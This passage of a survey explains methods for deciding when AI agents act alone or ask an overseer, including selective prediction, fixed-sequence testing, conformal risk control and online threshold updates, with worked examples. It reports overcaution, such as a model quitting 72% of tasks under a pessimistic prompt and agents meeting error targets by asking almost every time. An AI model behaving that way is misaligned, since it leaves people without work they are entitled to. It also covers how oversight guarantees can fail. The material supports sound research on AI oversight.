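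Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods for handing control to an expert in 19 environments, which were games and simulated robot tasks. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random at a well-chosen rate beat more sophisticated methods in several. Triggers based on the agent's confidence clearly outperformed novelty detection in 10 environments, the opposite of the CoinRun result. A trigger trained with access to the test conditions did substantially better in 10 environments, which suggests that triggers could be much improved. Danesh and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the simplicity of the triggers, most of which compare a single score with a threshold.

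Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested a cruder approach on language models in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. They gave 12 models 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and smart locks, and left important details out of the instructions. One version of the prompt told the model to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information. On a scale from 0 to 3, this raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Just allowing the models to quit raised safety by 0.17.

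Results varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. GPT-5 quit 12% and went from 1.8 to 2.1, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit. Helpfulness probably fell so little because the tasks were designed to make agents fail. Most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, so they had little to lose by quitting. Another language model scored the agents, and no mentor answered their questions. The experiment therefore shows that telling an agent to be pessimistic can change its behavior, but it doesn't show how often an agent would interrupt someone during ordinary work.

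### How good the mentor has to be

The theoretical guarantees are all relative to the mentor's performance. A mentor who avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 per decision has only a 37% chance of making 10,000 decisions without one, and an agent that matches this mentor is no safer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

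Safe behavior isn't always optimal, though. Cohen and Hutter's agent can surpass a mediocre mentor, as the coin example shows. An earlier method by Kosoy, which Plaut and colleagues compare with their own, can reach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. But it assumes a finite number of situations and of hypotheses about the world.

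An unsafe answer from the mentor can do lasting damage. If the mentor deletes a shared branch by mistake, Cohen and Hutter's agent treats the deletion as a precedent, and an agent that measures distance from past answers treats similar deletions as familiar. Both designs also assume that the mentor follows one policy throughout. The two team leads who disagree about force-pushes would satisfy that assumption only if the agent's models included their schedule.

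A mentor who demonstrates actions has an easier job than an overseer who approves them. As Cohen and Hutter note, a mentor may fail to recognize that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry it out. A developer who would check and delete old branches one at a time is a safe mentor, but might approve a 40-line script that deletes a branch it should keep. A bound on approval depends on the overseer's ability to judge the script. Asking for a demonstration avoids this dependence, but takes much more of the developer's time than a yes or no.

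## Selective prediction: certifying the error rate among actions taken

Selective prediction needs only a confidence score, which most agents can produce in some form, and yes-or-no verdicts from an overseer. It uses past verdicts to work out how high the score must be before the agent may act without asking. It doesn't require exact distances or complete world-models, which are hard to obtain.

A *selective predictor* combines a predictor with a rule for when to withhold its prediction. For an agent, the prediction is that the overseer would approve the proposed action, and withholding it means asking. The agent acts if its confidence score reaches a threshold *λ* and asks otherwise. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, the share of actions taken without asking, and usually raises selective risk, the error rate among those actions. The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against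 coverage for every threshold. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used such curves to compare two confidence scores for the same image classifier. When the classifier answered 60% of cases, its error rate was 10% with one score and more than 20% with the other.

The score doesn't have to be a probability, because only the order of the cases affects the curve. If scores range from 0 to 1, for example, squaring them all leaves the curve unchanged. Rabanser (2025) points out in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that recalibration therefore can't correct a bad ranking if it preserves the order. A perfect score would rank every proposal the overseer would refuse below all the others. If the overseer would approve 93% of proposals, the agent could then act on 93% of its decisions without taking an unapproved action. Rabanser attributes the gap between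 this ideal and a real curve to noise in the answers, a model too simple for the task, ranking errors, small samples, and a remainder that includes changed conditions.

A developer sees only the curve for one sample of past cases, which may be a lucky one. The guarantee therefore has to allow for chance:

Pr(*R*(*λ̂*) ≤ *α*) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

*R*(*λ*) is the selective risk at threshold *λ*, and *λ̂* is the threshold chosen from the calibration set. With *α* = 0.10 and *δ* = 0.05, a team has at least a 95% chance of drawing a calibration set that yields a threshold at which the overseer would refuse at most 10% of the actions taken. The team still has to choose *α*, but it doesn't have to estimate the costs *c* and *C*. Geifman and El-Yaniv consider this an advantage because costs are often hard to state, for example when a self-driving system hands control back to the driver.

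### Testing thresholds from the strictest down

A developer who tries many thresholds on the calibration cases will find some that look safe by luck. Taking the lowest threshold at which the overseer refused no more than 10% of those cases therefore repeats the mistake of trusting the best-looking action. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this with a union bound. Their method, *selection with guaranteed risk*, runs a binary search over the thresholds and divides *δ* equally among the thresholds tested. With 500 calibration cases there are nine tests, so each gets an error allowance of 0.05/9.

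*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids dividing *δ*:

1. Before looking at the verdicts, list the thresholds from strictest to loosest.
2. At the strictest threshold, count the calibration cases that score at least that high, and how many of them the overseer refused.
3. Compute the exact binomial upper bound on the refusal rate, the mirror image of the lower bound on approval.
4. If the bound is at most *α*, go on to the next threshold. Otherwise, stop.
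5. Use the last threshold that passed. If none did, the agent asks about everything.

Suppose a developer has 500 verdicts and sets *α* = 0.10 and *δ* = 0.05:

| Threshold | Cases at or above it | Refusals | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 6.2% | Passes |
| 0.95 | 200 | 8 | 4% | 7.1% | Passes |
| 0.90 | 300 | 18 | 6% | 8.8% | Passes |
| 0.85 | 400 | 32 | 8% | 10.6% | Fails |

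At a threshold of 0.85, the overseer refused 8% of the cases, but the true rate could plausibly be above 10%. The developer therefore stops lowering the threshold and uses 0.90, which gives coverage of about 60%. With more data, the same 8% refusal rate would pass, since 56 refusals in 700 cases give an upper bound of 9.9%.

The fixed order lets every test use the full 5%. Suppose 0.85 is the first threshold on the list whose true refusal rate exceeds 10%. The developer can end up with an unsafe threshold only if 0.85 passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many thresholds come after it. If the developer had divided the 5% among nine tests, the upper bound at 0.90 would have been 10.4%, and that threshold would have failed too.

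The drawback is that the search ends at the first threshold that fails, even if a looser one would have passed. This can easily happen at the start of the list, because if fewer than 29 cases clear the strictest threshold, the bound stays above 10% even when the overseer approved all of them. The list should therefore start at a threshold that enough cases clear, which the developer can check from the scores without looking at the verdicts.

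*Learn then Test* (2021) generalizes the idea. For each setting of a system, it tests the hypothesis that the risk is too high, and it keeps only the settings for which the test rejects that hypothesis. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the risk can be the average of any loss function, and that the method works however good or bad the underlying model is. A developer could count an unapproved deletion as 1 and an unwanted formatting change as 0.01. The binomial bound doesn't apply to graded losses like these, but Hoeffding's does.

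### Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied fixed-sequence testing to language models that judge other models' output. The judge is given a request and two responses, and predicts which response most human annotators would prefer, which is close to predicting an overseer's verdict. If the judge isn't confident enough, a stronger model takes over, and if no model is confident enough, the system abstains.

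The method needs a good confidence score, but the probabilities the judges gave their own answers were too high. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests to chatbots, the average gap between confidence and agreement was 0.217. Jung and colleagues replaced these probabilities with *simulated annotators*. They prompted the model five times, each time with five examples of one annotator's past choices, and asked it to predict that annotator's next choice. The confidence score is the average probability of the preferred response over the five prompts, so it falls when the simulated annotators disagree.

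This reduced the gap to 0.095. But when Jung and colleagues labeled the examples at random, the gap still fell to 0.113, so most of the improvement on this dataset didn't depend on imitating real people. For a coding agent, the examples could be past verdicts from several team leads.

The full system is a cascade of three judges: Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo. Each judge's threshold comes from the calibration cases that the earlier judges left undecided. Each judge gets a third of *δ*, so the union bound covers all three. The cascade's risk is a weighted average of the judges' risks, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

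Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on TL;DR, a dataset of posts with pairs of summaries. They used 500 calibration cases, set *δ* to 0.1, and aimed for 90% agreement with people. They then repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accepting any confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
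| GPT-4, lowest threshold with observed disagreement under 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Choosing a threshold by its observed error rate missed the 10% target in about half the runs. This is expected, because the method picks a threshold where observed disagreement is just under 10%, and the true rate is about as likely to be above 10% as below it. The cascade reached the target in 90.8% of runs, in line with *δ* = 0.1, and its coverage was only two percentage points lower. The comparison doesn't isolate the coverage lost to the bound, because the cascade also used different judges, with GPT-4 making only 43.5% of its judgments.

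On ChatArena, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, the cascade reached a target of 85% in 91.0% of runs, with a coverage of 63.2%. It tended to abstain where annotators disagreed more. On average, 81.5% sided with the majority in the cases it left undecided, compared with 90.2% in the cases it judged. An agent with a similar score would tend to ask about actions on which overseers might disagree.

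### Newer judges and more options

The models in those experiments are now old, but later work has tested parts of the method on newer ones. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested simulated annotators on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. It measured the chance that a correct judgment gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless score. Simulated annotators reached 0.59 to 0.69 with five calls to the model. A simpler method, which averages the probabilities from two judgments made with the order of the responses swapped, reached 0.69 to 0.81 with two calls.

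Thresholds chosen by observed error again exceeded the target error rate, averaging 11.6% for the smaller model and 12.4% for the larger one on a benchmark where the target was 10%. SCOPE's correction keeps the error rate within the target on average over calibration sets. This is weaker than a guarantee that the threshold from a single calibration set meets the target with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

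Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, tested open-weight judges of up to 120 billion parameters on choosing among ten responses instead of two. The target was 81% agreement in at least 90% of runs. Versions of the original method reached 81% agreement in only 48% to 79% of runs, while a two-stage version did so in more than 90%. The two-stage version first draws up a shortlist likely to contain the response people prefer, then either picks from it or abstains.

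Li and colleagues blame the failures on poor ranking, because with many options a higher confidence score no longer reliably means a lower risk. But the argument for fixed-sequence testing doesn't require risk to rise steadily as the threshold falls, so a poor ranking should reduce coverage and leave the guarantee intact. Measurement may explain part of the shortfall, since a run can miss the target on a finite test set even when its true agreement rate is high enough. It doesn't explain all of it, because for the largest judge on TL;DR, one single-stage version averaged 85% agreement with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the results followed a bell curve, nearly every run would have been above 81%, yet the reported success rate is 76%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the guarantee.

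An agent that drafts ten plans can avoid the problem by picking its favorite first and then predicting a yes-or-no verdict on that plan alone. If the calibration set consists of favorites picked the same way, the bound already accounts for the tendency of the best-looking plan to be overrated.

An agent can also look for more evidence before it asks. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge that is unsure about a factual answer searches the web and scores the answer again, and it abstains only if it is still unsure. For one judge on a set of difficult questions, with a target error rate of 20%, searching raised coverage from 7% to 82%.

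A second chance adds a second threshold, so the developer has to search many pairs of thresholds for the best one. The exact bound holds only for a pair fixed in advance, so the search needs a correction. Badshah and colleagues report results with this correction only as a more conservative variant. In their main results, the average error rate stayed within the target in every configuration, but often so narrowly that some individual runs probably exceeded it.

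No threshold can make an uninformative score useful. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a commercial judge that hands uncertain cases to a stronger language model, and the study includes GPT-6. On prose with no reference answer, every judge tested was close to chance but still confident. Fixed-sequence testing would probably certify no threshold in that setting, so the agent would ask every time.

### What the guarantee leaves out

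The guarantee limits the average error rate across everything the agent does without asking. Suppose the 300 cases above the 0.90 threshold included 15 deletions on the shared server, and the overseer refused all 15. Those would be 15 of the 18 refusals, and the threshold would still pass. An agent using it would keep deleting shared branches without asking whenever its score was high enough, even though the overseer had never approved such a deletion. Separate thresholds for each kind of action would prevent this, but each kind would then need at least as many verdicts as a tally does.

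Actions just above a threshold are also riskier than the average action above it. In the worked example, the overseer refused 14 of the 100 cases that scored between 0.85 and 0.90. With more data, the developer could still have certified the 0.85 threshold, because the overseer refused only 8% of all the cases above it. But if an unapproved action is as bad as ten questions, the cost rule requires asking about any action with a refusal rate above 10%. An agent using the 0.85 threshold would act in all the cases between 0.85 and 0.90, although asking would be better. A certified average therefore can't replace a bound on the individual action when one mistake is serious.

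An agent can also satisfy the guarantee by asking almost every time. In the web-search experiment, the judges met a target error rate of 5% on two of the four benchmarks by reducing coverage to nearly zero, which left almost all the work to people.

### Learning to defer

In selective prediction, the decision to hand over a case depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong. *Learning to defer* also takes into account how likely the overseer is to be right. The developer trains the agent and the rule for handing over together, using cases with both the overseer's answer and the correct one. The agent can then learn to keep cases that are hard for it but harder for the overseer.

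This amounts to letting *q*, the probability that the overseer's answer is correct, vary in Shaikh's threshold, *q* − *c*/*C*. Suppose *c*/*C* is 0.05 and the agent is 90% sure of each of two actions. One concerns branches, which the overseer knows well (*q* = 0.99), and the other a database that someone else built (*q* = 0.80). The thresholds are 0.94 and 0.75, so the agent should ask about the branches and act on the database without asking.

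Learning to defer helps when the correct answer doesn't depend on the overseer's approval, such as whether a migration will lose data. If the aim is to do only what the overseer would approve, the overseer's answer is correct by definition, so *q* is 1 everywhere and the rule reduces to the ordinary cost threshold. Learning to defer also lets an agent overrule a person it considers less competent, which an overseer may not want for actions that need permission.

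### A budget for computer-use agents

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) applies confidence-based escalation to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A small open-weight model begins each task and hands it to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, when the small model seems likely to fail. LEASH compares the small model's internal activations with those recorded during earlier tasks and computes a score that rises as they resemble past failures more than past successes. It checks before the task starts and after every action.

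The developer sets the thresholds by deciding how many tasks to hand over. If the developer wants to hand over 50% of all tasks, and the first check hands over 30% of all tasks at the start, the second check has to hand over 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, of the remaining tasks. LEASH takes the highest score from each earlier task that passed the first check, because a single step above the threshold triggers a handover. It then sets the threshold so that 29% of these scores lie above it.

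On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, one small model succeeded 37.4% of the time alone. With LEASH, which escalated 64% of tasks to Opus 5, the success rate was 73.7%. Running every task on Opus 5 gave 72.9% and cost 24% more than LEASH. Escalating the same share of tasks at random gave 61.7%. Part of LEASH's lead over random escalation comes from a separate feature, in which the small model keeps monitoring after the handover and can make Opus 5 reconsider an action. Without that feature, LEASH's success rate was 67.9%. The score that LEASH checks after each action predicted failure only modestly, ranking a failing step above a successful one 58% and 61% of the time on the two models tested.

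LEASH sets its thresholds to fit a budget, which approximately controls how often the small model hands over to a stronger one. The thresholds don't certify any limit on how often the small model fails when it continues on its own. A budget is useful when the overseer has time for only ten questions a day, but the agent may then act on cases it should have asked about. LEASH also consults a stronger model rather than a person, and it measures whether the task succeeded rather than whether anyone would have approved of each step.

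A developer could certify such a threshold with fixed-sequence testing on a separate set of tasks, but this would require more data. The largest set of earlier tasks in one analysis had 99. If the small model kept 36 of 99 new tasks and completed all 36, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 8%. One failure would raise it to about 12.5%.

Wang and colleagues also note that their score estimates how likely the small model is to fail, not how much escalating the task would help. If both models struggle with the same task, escalating it adds cost without improving the result. Learning-to-defer methods are meant to account for whether escalation would help.

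## Conformal abstention and online conformal control

The triggers so far predict whether the overseer would approve a single proposed action. Sometimes it is harder to tell what the user meant. "Clean up old branches" could mean deleting merged branches on the user's machine, deleting them on the server, or only listing the candidates. *Conformal prediction* turns the agent's probabilities for these options into a short list, called a *prediction set*, which contains the right option with a chosen probability. The agent can act when the set holds one option and ask when it holds several.

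### Split conformal prediction

The usual version sets aside some past cases for calibration. Suppose an overseer has identified the right option for 19 past requests, and the developer accepts a miss rate *α* of 0.10, meaning that the set may leave out the right option 10% of the time.

1. For each past request, subtract the probability that the agent gave to the right option from 1. The result is the *nonconformity score*, which is high when the right option looked unlikely to the agent.
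2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.9, or the 18th smallest. Suppose it is 0.72.
3. For a new request, keep every option with a score of at most 0.72, which means a probability of at least 0.28.

If the agent gives 0.55 to deleting merged local branches, 0.33 to deleting merged branches on the server and 0.12 to listing them, the set contains the two deletions, and the agent asks which one the user wants. If a clearer request gives the local deletion 0.93, the set contains only that option and the agent goes ahead.

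Gibbs and Candès (2021) explain why the method works in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. If the 20 requests are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new request's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has an 18/20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the right option. The guarantee holds even when the probabilities are inaccurate, but the sets get longer, so the agent asks more often.

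The position in step 2 exists only if there are at least 19 cases for a miss rate of 0.05, 99 for 0.01 and 999 for 0.001. A tally needs about three times as many approvals to certify the same rates with 95% confidence. Conformal prediction needs less data because its guarantee is weaker. The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 19 cases and a 90% target, about one calibration set in 12 produces prediction sets that contain the right option less than 80% of the time.

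### Acting when one option is left

An early system with this trigger was KnowNo, a robot planner presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023). Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model drafts four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here." KnowNo uses the model's probabilities for the five options as the scores. If only one option remains in the prediction set, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks one.

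If that person always answers correctly, the robot can choose a wrong step only when the set leaves out the right one, so a guarantee on how often the sets contain the right steps also covers how often the plans are correct. Ren and colleagues also wanted the guarantee to hold with 99% confidence for the one calibration set they had. With their 400 calibration cases, this requires aiming for about 89% to meet a target of 85%.

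KnowNo scores a multi-step task by the lowest probability that the model gave to any of its correct steps. Calibrating on whole tasks accounts for how small risks add up over many steps, without a union bound. The 400 examples took about four hours to label.

The robot met its targets but needed a lot of help. When it sorted toy food on a table with a target of 75%, its plans were right in 76% of trials, compared with 41% when it never asked. It asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. On a set of kitchen tasks, Ren and colleagues replaced the original model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favor the last two options regardless of their content. The plans still met the 85% target, but the robot needed help in 86% of tasks, up from 67% with the original model.

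*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the same trigger to debates between language models. Three models discussed multiple-choice questions for four rounds, and the method, *conformal social choice*, averaged the probabilities they stated. It acts if the prediction set holds one answer, passes those answers to a person if the set holds several, and calls for a full review if the set is empty. With *α* = 0.05, the sets contained the right answer 93.0% to 97.6% of the time, depending on the subject and the round.

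Agreement among the models was a poor guide to correctness. On 4,158 questions from MMLU-Pro, the models ended the debate unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer 586 times. In 81.9% of those cases the final set held more than one answer, so the system would have asked. It would also have asked about 31.9% of the unanimous answers that were right. A simple threshold of 0.95 on the top probability did about as well, catching 79.4% of the wrong answers and needlessly flagging 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal version adds a coverage guarantee and a list of alternatives for the person.

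Coverage can also differ from accuracy when only one option is left. On law questions, only 6.2% of debates reached a single answer, so an overall miss rate of 5% could have made most of those answers wrong. In fact, 90% of those reached before the final round were right.

Wang and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not carry over to a system that chooses when to stop. Each round has its own threshold, and 95% coverage holds for any round chosen in advance. Acting in the first round that leaves a single answer would save time, but the choice of round would then depend on the debate. If each of the four rounds misses the right answer on a different 5% of questions, a system that stops early could miss it on up to 20%. On engineering questions, accuracy among newly settled cases fell from 96.9% in the first round to 84.6% in the third and 70% in the fourth, although the last figure is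 based on only about ten questions. Allowing each round a miss rate of 1.25% would restore 95% coverage by the union bound, but the sets would be larger and the system would ask more often.

When several people could answer, the set can also help the agent decide whom to ask. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, send each ambiguous case to the expert who has been most accurate at telling apart the options in that set. An agent choosing between two ways of changing a database would ask the colleague who has best distinguished those two, even if someone else is more reliable overall. Bary, Macq and Petit also point out that, with the probability-based score, accepting a higher miss rate usually shrinks the sets and reduces the number of questions, but beyond some point it leaves many sets empty, and those cases go to a person too.

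Prediction sets are less useful when the only options are "approve" and "refuse," because a set that contains both shows the overseer only that the agent is unsure. For such verdicts, it makes more sense to control errors directly.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from missed options to any bounded loss that never rises as the rule becomes more cautious. For an agent that acts when its confidence reaches a threshold *λ*, the loss can be 1 if it acts without approval and 0 otherwise, including whenever it asks. Raising *λ* can turn an action into a question but never a question into an action, so the loss can only fall. The developer picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

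(unapproved actions among the *n* calibration cases + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

The added 1 counts the new case as a mistake, because nobody knows yet whether it is one. To see why this works, suppose the developer did know, and chose the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all *n* + 1 cases was at most *α*. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss would also be at most *α*. The real threshold is at least as strict because it counts the new case as a mistake, so the expected loss cannot be higher.

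With the 500 verdicts from the fixed-sequence example and *α* = 0.05, a threshold of 0.90 lets through 18 refusals, and 19/501 is 3.8%, which passes. A threshold of 0.85 lets through 32, and 33/501 is 6.6%, which fails. The method chooses the lowest threshold that lets through no more than 24 refusals, which lies between these two. The correction adds only 0.2 percentage points to the refusal rate, whereas Hoeffding's margin for 500 cases at 95% confidence would be 5.5 points, more than the 5% allowed.

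As with prediction sets, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. An average of 5% alone implies only that at most one calibration set in ten has a true rate of 50% or more. The spread is usually much narrower. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on the share of polyp tissue that a medical image model missed. The missed share averaged 9.9% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

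### Wrong actions as a share of all cases

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied this rule to a language model that can answer a question or decline to. It bounds the chance that the model answers *and* is wrong. Every question it declines counts as a success, so the limit on the error rate among the answers it gives is *α* divided by coverage. The same holds for an agent that asks its overseer:

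| Share of cases in which the agent acts | Highest possible share of wrong actions at *α* = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 80% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 100% |

The 5% limit counts errors as a share of all cases, so an agent that acts on 200 of 1,000 cases can be wrong in 50 of them, or 25% of its actions, without breaking the limit. An overseer who reads "at most 5% errors" as the error rate among the agent's actions would be badly misled. The limit can also be too easy to meet. If users would approve 93% of an agent's requests, the agent can stop asking altogether and still meet any limit *α* comfortably above 0.07.

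Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' results show the difference between the error rate over all questions and the error rate among answered questions. They tested Gemini Pro on questions about the order of events in a person's day, with *α* = 0.10 and 3,200 calibration cases. They compared two confidence scores. The first was the probability of the answer's text, and the second came from sampling ten more answers and having the model estimate how many agreed with the original. With either score, the model answered just over 8% of all questions incorrectly, but it declined 21.9% of questions with the text-probability score and 11.7% with the agreement score. The error rate among answered questions was therefore about 10.8% with the first score, which is above *α*, and 9.3% with the second.

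Calibration mattered most when data were scarce. With 15 cases, the added 1 takes up 6.25 percentage points (1/16) of the 10-point allowance. Using the agreement score, the model then declined about half the questions, compared with 18% when the threshold was based on the observed error rate alone. With 3,200 cases, the two methods gave almost the same result.

Applying the rule directly to selective risk doesn't work, because selective risk can rise as the threshold does. Suppose an agent acts 100 times and makes five errors. If a stricter threshold removes 60 good actions and no bad ones, the error rate among the actions it still takes rises from 5% to 12.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their method can miss its target by almost any amount when losses can rise in this way. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem.

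Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, offers another way around it, based on how stable the chosen threshold is. Rank the cases by confidence, remove one, choose the threshold again, and count how many places it moves. Let *K* be the largest such move. Wrong actions, as a share of all cases, then exceed *α* times coverage by at most

2 · max(*α*, 1 − *α*) · E[*K*] / (*n* + 1).

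With *α* = 0.10, 999 calibration cases and an average *K* of 10, the excess is at most 1.8% of all cases. This limits selective risk to 13% at 60% coverage and to 19% at 20% coverage. Angelopoulos states the limit on selective risk without dividing the excess by coverage, but the derivation requires that step. *K* tends to be small when the score ranks cases well and can be large when the error rate stays near *α* over a long stretch of the ranking. A developer can estimate *K* by resampling the calibration cases.

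### Correcting the threshold after every outcome

All of these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Weighted versions can allow for some known differences. Online methods drop this assumption and correct the rule after each outcome.

In *adaptive conformal inference*, the method that Gibbs and Candès introduced, the miss rate used to build the sets is itself adjustable. After each case it changes by

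*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ),

where *α* is the target, errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right option and 0 otherwise, and *γ* is the step size. With *α* = 0.10 and *γ* = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Gibbs and Candès tried this on forecasts of stock-market volatility. With a fixed miss rate, the forecasts for the mortgage company Fannie Mae missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rate, coverage over two-year windows stayed near the target of 90%.

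The long-run miss rate approaches *α* for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chooses. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because it concerns only the average over the whole stream. A method could satisfy it with sets that contain every option nine times out of ten and no options the tenth time, regardless of the cases. Convergence can also be slow. With this step size and a starting rate of 0.10, the proven upper bound on the gap between the actual rate and the target is 181/*T* after *T* cases. This bound is still 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and takes 18,100 cases to fall to one percentage point.

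Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, skip the prediction set and adjust the decision rule itself. Let *λ* be a dial for caution, such as the confidence an agent needs before it acts without asking. After each decision, the agent updates it by

*λ* ← *λ* + *η*(loss − *α*).

With *α* = 0.05 and a step size *η* of 0.02, an unapproved action raises the threshold by 0.019, and every other decision lowers it by 0.001. (Lekeufack and colleagues write the rule with the opposite sign, so that a larger *λ* means bolder decisions.)

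The proof takes two steps. Adding up all the updates over *T* decisions and rearranging gives

average loss = *α* + (final *λ* − initial *λ*) / (*ηT*).

The average can therefore stay far above *α* only if *λ* keeps climbing. But there is some level, *λ*_safe, at which the agent always asks. Once *λ* reaches it, the losses stop and *λ* comes back down, so it can never rise more than one step above that level. This gives

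average loss ≤ *α* + ((*λ*_safe − initial *λ*)/*η* + 1) / *T*.

The argument requires the most cautious setting to be safe, but it makes no assumptions about the accuracy of the confidence score or where the cases come from. Lekeufack and colleagues allow for a delay before caution takes effect, since a moving robot may need several steps to change course.

How much the guarantee is worth early on depends on where the agent starts. Suppose its confidence is always below 1, so that it asks about everything at *λ* = 1. The highest average loss the bound permits is then:

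| Decisions so far | Starting at *λ* = 0 (acts on everything) | Starting at *λ* = 1 (asks about everything) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 10.1% | 5.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.5% | 5.01% |

An agent that starts at zero could take 53 unapproved actions in a row before the threshold reached 1. If it starts at 1, its unapproved actions can never exceed 5% of its decisions by more than one. But it then starts slowly, because each question lowers the threshold by only 0.001, so it must ask 100 questions before it acts on a confidence of 0.90. A larger *η* shortens this period but makes the threshold swing more widely. A step size that is too small is also risky. In Lekeufack and colleagues' simulation of a robot crossing a busy area, the robot collided with people when *η* was near zero.

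As with a conservative bandit, good behavior lets the agent make more mistakes later, and here 19 questions make up for one unapproved action. After 10,000 decisions without a mistake, an agent that started at 1 would have a *λ* of −9. If it then moved to a repository where the overseer refused everything, it could take 527 unapproved actions in a row before it always asked again. Stopping *λ* from falling below zero would reduce that to 53. This floor doesn't weaken the bound, because it only makes the agent more cautious.

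### Calibrated Collective Oversight

An agent with many possible actions may have better choices than going ahead with its favorite or asking. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use the same update to decide how far an agent may depart from a safe baseline. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, a panel of reviewers scores every candidate action. The reviewers can be weaker models or simple checks. The penalty for an action *a* is the total difference between its scores and those of the baseline *a*₀:

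Δ(*a*) = Σᵢ |*q*ᵢ(*a*) − *q*ᵢ(*a*₀)|.

The agent takes the action with the highest *U*(*a*) − *λ*Δ(*a*), where *U* is its own estimate of the action's usefulness and Δ is the total difference between the reviewers' scores for that action and their scores for a baseline action, here asking. Suppose the agent rates deleting the branches 0.9, listing them 0.6 and asking 0.4, and Δ is 1.6 for deleting and 0.1 for listing. The agent deletes the branches if *λ* is below 0.2, lists them if *λ* is between 0.2 and 2, and asks if *λ* is 2 or more. As mistakes raise *λ*, the agent gives up the action that worries the reviewers well before it gives up the harmless one.

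The reviewers must score harmful actions differently from the baseline, but they don't need to agree on what the agent should do. If the scores differ only slightly, *λ* must be very large for the penalty to outweigh the agent's preference. Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it applies even to an action that every reviewer considers better than asking.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five reviewers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each looked at one ethical concern, such as honesty or harm. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the results were:

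| Target violation rate | Actual rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The actual rates came closer to the targets than the theorem requires. These runs started at *λ* = 0 with a step size of 0.1, so even if *λ* = 1 were enough to force the baseline everywhere, the bound after 100 steps would be 11 percentage points above the target. At the 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as it did with no penalty, although rewards varied too much between runs to tell which was higher. In a separate software test, targets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% gave actual rates of 1.3%, 5.0%, 9.7% and 17.0%.

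The game made two of the method's assumptions easy to satisfy. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations in every available action, so the agent learned its loss after each step. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the baseline was safe by definition.

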